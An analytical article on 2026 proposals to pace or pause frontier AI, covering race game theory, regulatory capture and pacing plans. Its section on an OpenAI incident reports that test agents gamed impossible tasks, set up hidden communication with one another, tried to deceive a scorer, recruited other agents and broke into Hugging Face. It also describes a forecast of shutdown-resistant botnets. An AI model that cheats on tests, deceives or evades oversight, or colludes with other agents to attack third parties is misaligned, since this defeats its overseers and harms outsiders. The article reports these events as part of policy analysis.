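# Proposals to Slow Frontier AI Development and the Charge That They Serve Political Control

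## What slowing AI development means

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. During 2026, several of these companies' leaders, more than a thousand of their employees and some outside groups proposed slowing this work down through company rules, national law or international agreement. They feared that models were gaining abilities faster than anyone could learn to control them. Critics answered that a slowdown cannot work, would protect the companies proposing it, or would give governments control over AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most prominent advocates of slowing down, so he and his company are parties to the dispute.

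### How developers build a frontier model, and where they could slow down

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a very large amount of text, images and other data. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and usually largest stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

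Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific task. Developers then refine it in post-training, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises unwanted ones. They typically alternate between further training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, and the company deploys the result to customers or its own staff.

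Limits could apply at several of these points. Pretraining is the obvious target because it needs so much compute (the computing power used to train or run models) and because large data centres are hard to hide. But a limit on pretraining alone would restrict progress less than it once would have, because more of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. Developers behind the frontier can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it requires a stronger model to begin with, but it lets these developers catch up at low cost.

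Companies can also slow down at the testing and release stage by holding a model back until their own staff or an outside evaluator has finished checking it. This keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but it may not slow development if the company's engineers keep using the model to build the next one.

AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of building more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for the end point, a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and says that AI is not there yet. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) uses the term more loosely and says that it is starting to happen across the industry, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from the different definitions.

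Anthropic's evidence varies in quality. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its value. A test that the company repeats with every new model provides stronger evidence. Researchers ask the model to speed up code that trains a small AI without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still chose the goal in each case.

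If each AI model shortens the work on the next, safety research that takes a fixed number of months falls further behind with every round. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would therefore slow AI research itself. For example, a waiting period would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier.

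### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. Under Amodei's September 2026 proposal, for example, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them, which means making them pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had done so.

A pause temporarily stops the training or development of models above a stated level. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), for example, called for a six-month pause. A ban has no fixed end date. In 2025 the same nonprofit published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

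Pausing and pacing are not always distinct. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary full stop among its options for pacing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants to slow down. So an objection to a pause may not apply to pacing, though some calls for pacing may amount to a pause of a few months.

### The open letter of March 2023

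The Future of Life Institute's letter, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Other AI research could continue. Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested the compute used in a training run as a workable measure of "more powerful".

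The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. The count eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were false because the text got out before its planned release and people maliciously added others' names.

No general pause followed. That year, a former Google employee who supported a pause wrote in The Conversation that the industry showed "no sign of slowing down" (*I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*). Developers were still training larger and more capable models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

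Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023, and asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying.

This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is weaker against the letter's other proposals, which included new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, auditors and liability rules. Nobody needed a more capable model to start on those, and Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 includes time for public deliberation. Anthropic was also one of the labs the letter addressed, so he was not judging it as an outsider.

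### Why a company may not slow down alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next defined level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It reasoned in its new policy, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted, that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

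The reasoning may be correct, but any company can use it at almost any time, since there will usually be a less careful rival to point to. Labs can also stop alone, at least briefly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A long slowdown is harder to sustain alone, because every month reduces a company's lead over the next developer. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally.

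The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this pressure from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the numbers below in *Against racing to AGI* in order to dispute them. They had mainly states in mind, but the structure is the same for two companies. Higher numbers are better, and company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

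| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, does not fix this by itself. Even if A knew for certain that B was slowing, A would still gain by racing, 4 against 3. Something has to change the payoffs. Let a regulator impose a fine worth *f* points on anyone who races:

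- Racing against a rival who slows now pays 4 − *f*, which is less than 3 once *f* exceeds 1.
- Racing against a rival who races pays 2 − *f*, which is less than 0 once *f* exceeds 2.

With a fine above 2, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Penalties also depend on verification, because if inspectors detect only half of all violations, the fine must exceed 4 to have the same effect. Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish a cheat without a fine, by going back to racing. A company that cheats then gains one point once and loses one point in every later round. This threat works on a company that expects many later rounds, but not on one that expects the first round to decide the race.

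*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a possible race to superintelligence between the United States and China, rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description. Such a race would risk war and loss of control over the AI, the argument runs, so even the likely winner should prefer that nobody races. The result is an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. Here are its payoffs, with A and B as the two sides:

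| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B. If B slows, slowing gives A 10 rather than 2, and if B races, racing gives A 1 rather than 0. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average of 10*p*, while racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Slowing is better when *p* exceeds one ninth, about 11%.

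Inspections can therefore be enough here without any fine, even if they are quite imperfect, because they only have to raise each side's confidence above that threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma no level of confidence is high enough, but a moderate penalty can turn it into the other game. If a company that races is certain to be fined 1.5, the payoffs become 3 for slowing together, 2.5 for racing against a rival who slows and 0.5 for racing together. Each company will then slow if it is more than 50% sure that the other will.

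Which game the companies or countries are playing depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they value winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but only just. On their numbers, racing does as well as slowing if the rival slows and better if the rival races, so racing would need some further drawback to make this a true assurance game.

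Other models rest on equally contestable assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Anyone who pauses alone must lose under that formula, which has no term for a disaster that strikes both. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two racers get 2 points each in a single round and two cautious players get 1 each, a structure known as Deadlock. Only the risk that builds up over the whole game creates a dilemma. Two cautious players can expect 59 points each in total, while two racers can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so mutual caution is better only when the risk of ruin from racing is above about 13%. People who put the risk well below such a threshold will see an agreement to slow down as a loss, and better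 inspections will not change their minds.

The tables also treat A and B as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and finds conditions in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, and the model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. The asymmetry is plausible without that figure, and it complicates any plan that relies on the laggard following the leader's example.

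### Regulatory capture

An authority, usually a government, must impose fines and carry out inspections, and companies try to influence governments. Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. In a well-known American case, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided from 1938 which airlines could fly which interstate routes and at what fares. For four decades it let no new major carrier compete with the established ones. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's jurisdiction, charged much less. Congress voted to dismantle the system in 1978.

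The corresponding suspicion about AI is that a slowdown would freeze the present ranking of companies. In the tables, A and B both do well when both slow down, but the tables omit newcomers who might have overtaken them and customers who might have paid less. A rule can both protect established companies and reduce a real danger, so even if Anthropic would profit from a slowdown, the danger could still be real. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

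## The calls of June and July 2026 for an option to slow down

In January 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies said they would like progress to be slower. At Davos that month, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). On a panel with Amodei, which the World Economic Forum later transcribed, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might help society to "get this right" but would require some coordination.

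Amodei told the panel that he preferred Hassabis's timeline for human-level AI, five to ten years, to his own of one or two. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He wanted the United States to stop selling them chips instead. He said the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. By February he was open to slowing down together with China if each side could verify what the other was doing.

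He seems too confident about the companies. American rivals face much the same incentives as the two players in the tables above, there are more than two of them, and antitrust law may restrict what they can agree to.

### The Anthropic Institute's essay of 4 June

Anthropic turned such remarks into a public request with *When AI builds itself*, an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and by Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. A month earlier, Clark had said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said the company wanted to involve lawmakers before talk of recursive self-improvement began in earnest, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

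The essay also relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. METR estimates how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half of the time. That length has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Both rates are well above the old trend of roughly threefold a year, but these three models alone do not show growth speeding up.

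Anthropic also tested whether Claude can do research. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on the open alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured the strong model's performance, from 0% (equal to its weak supervisor) to 100% (equal to a strong model trained on correct answers). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

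The evidence that Claude can judge what to do next is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

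Favaro and Clark concede that speeding up one part of a process often just moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. They still think progress is unlikely to stall. They expect AI to take over much of the work of AI development while people continue to set the direction, and they consider full recursive self-improvement plausible. They warn that if it happens, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as each model builds the next.

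Favaro and Clark asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". To use it, several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark think this would be harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. A developer that cheated could also take the lead. One lab could pause alone immediately, but they think this would mostly change which company is ahead.

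In the essay, Anthropic also says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction, not a commitment, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has built. The essay does not specify what would trigger a slowdown, what would end it or who would decide these things. Anthropic did promise research on verification and meetings with policymakers and rival companies.

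Some coverage made the request sound much bolder than it was. The text of the Straits Times article *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) does not support its headline. Clark's description on CNN, which Quartz quoted, was closer to the essay. He compared AI development to a car with only a gas pedal and said people might one day want a brake.

### Amodei's proposal of 10 June for mandatory testing

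Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei made a proposal that governments could enact without an international agreement. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei defends that choice by arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He argues that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws in software has since shown that the risks are real, and that biological risks may soon follow.

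His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay, which included these elements:

- A qualified outside body must test every model above a set threshold of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.
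- The government may block or deter the deployment of a model that presents unacceptable risks. It may use this power only for those four risks, and the law must guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- The tester may be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- Companies must protect their model weights against theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

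None of this limits how fast a company may train its models. It could slow development indirectly, because a company that expects to fail a test has a reason to spend longer on safety. But a company could still use a blocked model internally, unless the law counted that as deployment.

Amodei says that the law needs safeguards against favouritism but does not say what they would be. This matters because the government was already holding up models without such a law. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the Trump administration spent June and July restricting frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A law that defined the risks and required outside tests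 might therefore constrain officials as well as companies, but only if its safeguards against favouritism worked.

The essay allows for unspecified tougher measures if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. It also calls for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. This makes the Anthropic Institute's condition that labs in several countries stop together harder to meet, because a government that expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" it has less reason to let in inspectors. Amodei's remarks at Davos suggest a larger lead as an answer, since it would let the democracies slow down without China's agreement.

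Even the domestic part went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Axios also predicted that Anthropic would be accused of trying to lock in its own dominance. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release, The Straits Times reported.

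### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of 28 July

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools for doing so do not exist yet. It does not ask any company to slow down, and it contains no date, capability threshold or trigger. Its request covers only automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Headlines again went further than the text, as in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling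 for a slowdown* (2026).

The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, more than 1,200 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these, 533 (47%) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies, such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 191 signatures are poor evidence of opinion there.

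The signatories' seniority is more striking than their number. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several Anthropic co-founders. Amodei was the only chief executive among the first 20 people listed on the website. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Meta declined to comment. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

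Many signatories added personal comments, and their reasons differ:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI fears an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI improves AI in a runaway process, and wants the companies to coordinate "to slow down the race". This is more than the statement requests.
- Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, points to tests in which AI agents discovered and exploited real software vulnerabilities.
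- Micah Carroll of OpenAI worries that new models arrive every couple of weeks and that work against misuse and misalignment may not keep up.
- Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thinks that society might not be ready for systems that exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.
- Laura Weidinger of Google objects to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology will serve the public interest.
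- John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Schulman's reason best fits the assurance game described above, since a public list of senior scientists could make each company more confident in the others. The list can do little more than that, because people who agree that an option to slow down is needed may still disagree about when to use it. For example, Song's concern might justify holding back one model until its safeguards are ready, whereas Gao's requires slowing the whole field.

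Some of the same companies had just signed a different letter. On 24 July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a defence of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Next Web described this as the opposite case. A company could in principle support both open access to models and an option to slow the frontier. But it cannot recall weights that the public has already downloaded, so open release near the frontier would make a slowdown harder to enforce.

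### Altman's change of position

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the 2023 letter as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Forkast. On 28 July 2026 he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen itself against the new capabilities. The next day he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported.

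Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security incident that he had felt "very viscerally", which makes a sincere change of mind plausible. But OpenAI remained free to carry on, because he said "may have to" without giving a condition under which the company would slow down. Forkast describes the training pause after the incident as covering only the model involved, whereas Axios reported a general pause.

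### The first objections

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, rejected the June request almost entirely. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he called a pause "literally impossible", even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". He doubted that Anthropic meant what it wrote, and he saw AI-written code as a sign that the technology is helpful, not that it is about to leap ahead. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Scientific American asked Anthropic how a brake would work and got no reply.

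Giansiracusa is right that the amount of code proves little. The supervision experiment is harder to dismiss because the agents designed the experiments themselves. His prediction about Musk is a serious problem for any voluntary pact, since one large holdout could spoil it. Musk's record is mixed. He signed the 2023 letter, and ABC7 reported that by late July 2026 he, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for an international standards body for new models. Neither step required him to slow down. But a law would not depend on his consent, so the objection is much weaker against binding rules than against promises.

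The Next Web collected two similar objections to the July statement. In one, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. The signatories had anticipated this, so they asked for an international effort and acknowledged that neither companies nor countries want to slow down alone. Still, better tools cannot make the Chinese or American government want to use them. The Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would hobble the United States against China, although Trump said he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a recent visit to Beijing.

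Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the simplest objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories cite the competitive pressure described earlier. That pressure may be a good reason for Amodei not to halt Anthropic's training, but it does not explain why the companies needed the government before they could start designing the tools, as Schulman urged. Each company could have funded research on verification, or published the exact conditions under which it would slow down, without giving up any of its lead.

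## Amodei's three-step proposal of September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In an earlier essay he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In the new essay he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress "will still seem fast". Pressure from inside the field had been growing. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced his resignation over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote the day before the essay appeared that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

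Amodei argues that models are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to align them. A recent incident showed how misaligned agents can behave when they work together, and stronger agents with the same faults could do enormous damage. Today's models are advanced enough for researchers to study these faults, he says, so extra time would lower the risk.

### Faster progress since the summer

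Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. The measurements in Anthropic's June essay end in the spring, too early to test this claim. Later evidence supports it for one company. In November a group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

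The acceleration would ease once spending levelled off if extra chips and staff explained it, but it could sustain itself if AI models are doing more of the research, since better models would speed up the research further. Amodei relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts for the claim that AI is driving the acceleration.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

His other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the break-in on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a failed attempt to cheat on a test grew into an attack on another company.

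OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could exchange messages, and within five days about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the exercises. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got those answers, so they tried to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

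Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The investigation supports much of this. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and recruiters sometimes pressed them hard to do so. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined it, even though they recognised it was unethical and outside their task.

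However, the agents sacrificed less than the word suggests. An agent gave up a test score or ended its run early, and recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. ABC News reported that some researchers also object to calling the agents "rogue" because they were working on a goal that people had set. People did set the goal of passing the test, but nobody asked the agents to attack another company, so the behavior was misaligned whether or not "rogue" is the right word.

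Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He also expects readers to blame OpenAI alone and replies that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His reply has independent support from METR, which had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These incidents show that such misbehaviour is common, but not that coordination on the scale seen in July is common.

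### The forecast of serious damage within a year

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would grow as models improved. He gives no calculation to support this forecast.

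It assumes that agents will become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned as they were in July. The first assumption is plausible because models have quickly improved at finding security flaws. The second is less certain because OpenAI has strong reasons to correct the mistakes that started the incident, such as the impossible tasks. But doing so would not remove the agents' willingness to join an attack they recognised as unethical.

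The forecast also requires agents that are hard to shut down. In July the attack on Hugging Face lost momentum partly because many agents' runs ended, including those of its main coordinators. A persistent botnet would need agents, or software they left behind, to keep working after the developer ended their runs. So Amodei is predicting new abilities as well as stronger versions of the old ones, and 6 months seems early for that. His case for slowing down depends on whether such abilities arrive before developers know how to prevent the misbehaviour, not on the exact date.

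### The three steps

Companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order, and Amodei expects some of them to be much harder than others.

| Step | What would happen | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get lasting, employee-like access to every frontier company | Each company, and governments if they are to make it compulsory |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | The companies, with government help where the law is an obstacle |
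| Global coordination | Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, as far as this is possible | Governments on both sides |

Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators immediately and promised them desks, access badges and company laptops. Amodei wants governments to require the same of the other frontier companies. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models. They would also examine how the company trains those models, because an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether the company skipped a check.

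Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks. But Amodei concedes that the company still chooses "what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). This is a good reason to give outsiders access, and it applies to every company that reports on itself.

The August investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve. Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on site. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Lasting access would remove the time limit, but the other restrictions could remain, depending on who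 chooses the questions, who can delete findings and whether the company can end the arrangement. Amodei's outline of the step does not specify these terms.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. This objection is sound for the voluntary version, because METR could embarrass Anthropic, which competes on safety, by revealing a broken promise, but it could not fine the company or halt a training run. The law that Amodei wants could resolve the objection if it included penalties and protected the evaluators' access.

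Evaluators also do not slow development by themselves. They can confirm that a company is keeping to a speed limit only if one exists and they can see enough of the company's work. Lifland (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026) points out that a company could evade almost any such limit by doing prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Evaluators with only a desk and a laptop would not detect that work. They would need a verified account of what the company's chips are doing.

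A limit would come from coordination among companies in democracies. The US government might have to grant waivers so that companies could agree on standards without breaking antitrust law. Even with waivers, each company would have an incentive to race, so an agreement without penalties would depend on how much the companies feared the risks and trusted one another.

The third step is the least detailed. Amodei wants the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He does not say in his outline what the democracies would offer in return. The chip coalition he proposed in June also gives China a reason to distrust any offer.

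### How slow is slow?

Amodei's outline sets no target speed, and it is unclear whether he wants one, because "unchecked AI progress" is ambiguous. If the phrase means progress in general, companies would need a common speed limit. If it means progress that no evaluator has checked, a company could go as fast as it liked as long as its models kept passing evaluation. Amodei defines pacing as companies taking adequate time and outsiders confirming that they have, which fits the second meaning better.

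In that case the speed depends on how demanding the evaluators are, and possibly nobody knows what they should demand. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a stricter version, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe or halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also points out that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, for instance if someone steals the research behind it.

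A speed limit would avoid some of these problems, but someone would have to choose what to measure and where to set the limit. One possible measure is METR's estimates of task length, which have recently doubled about every four months. Returning to the earlier doubling time of seven months would slow progress on this measure to about 57% of its current speed. Task lengths would still more than triple every year, so Amodei would be right that progress "will still seem fast". Companies could also train their models to do well on whatever measure the limit used.

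Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. As a result, he argued, opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters promise benefits that would not arrive. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, had doubted from the start that the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei returned to the subject in November and proposed principles for legislation.

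### What an extra year or two would achieve

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

The Hugging Face investigation supports him on this point. In six days, three outsiders learned a great deal about why agents cheat, how they recruit one another and what they try to hide. But developers can know why these agents joined an attack without knowing how to train the next ones to refuse. The supervision experiment described earlier suggests that AI agents could speed up the search for fixes, at least on smaller models.

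Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In his view, the field is more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research. This only partly contradicts Amodei. If an extra year reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, for example, Amodei could fairly say that the risk had fallen greatly and Lifland that it was still far too high. They disagree about both how hard alignment is and how much risk should remain before development continues at full speed.

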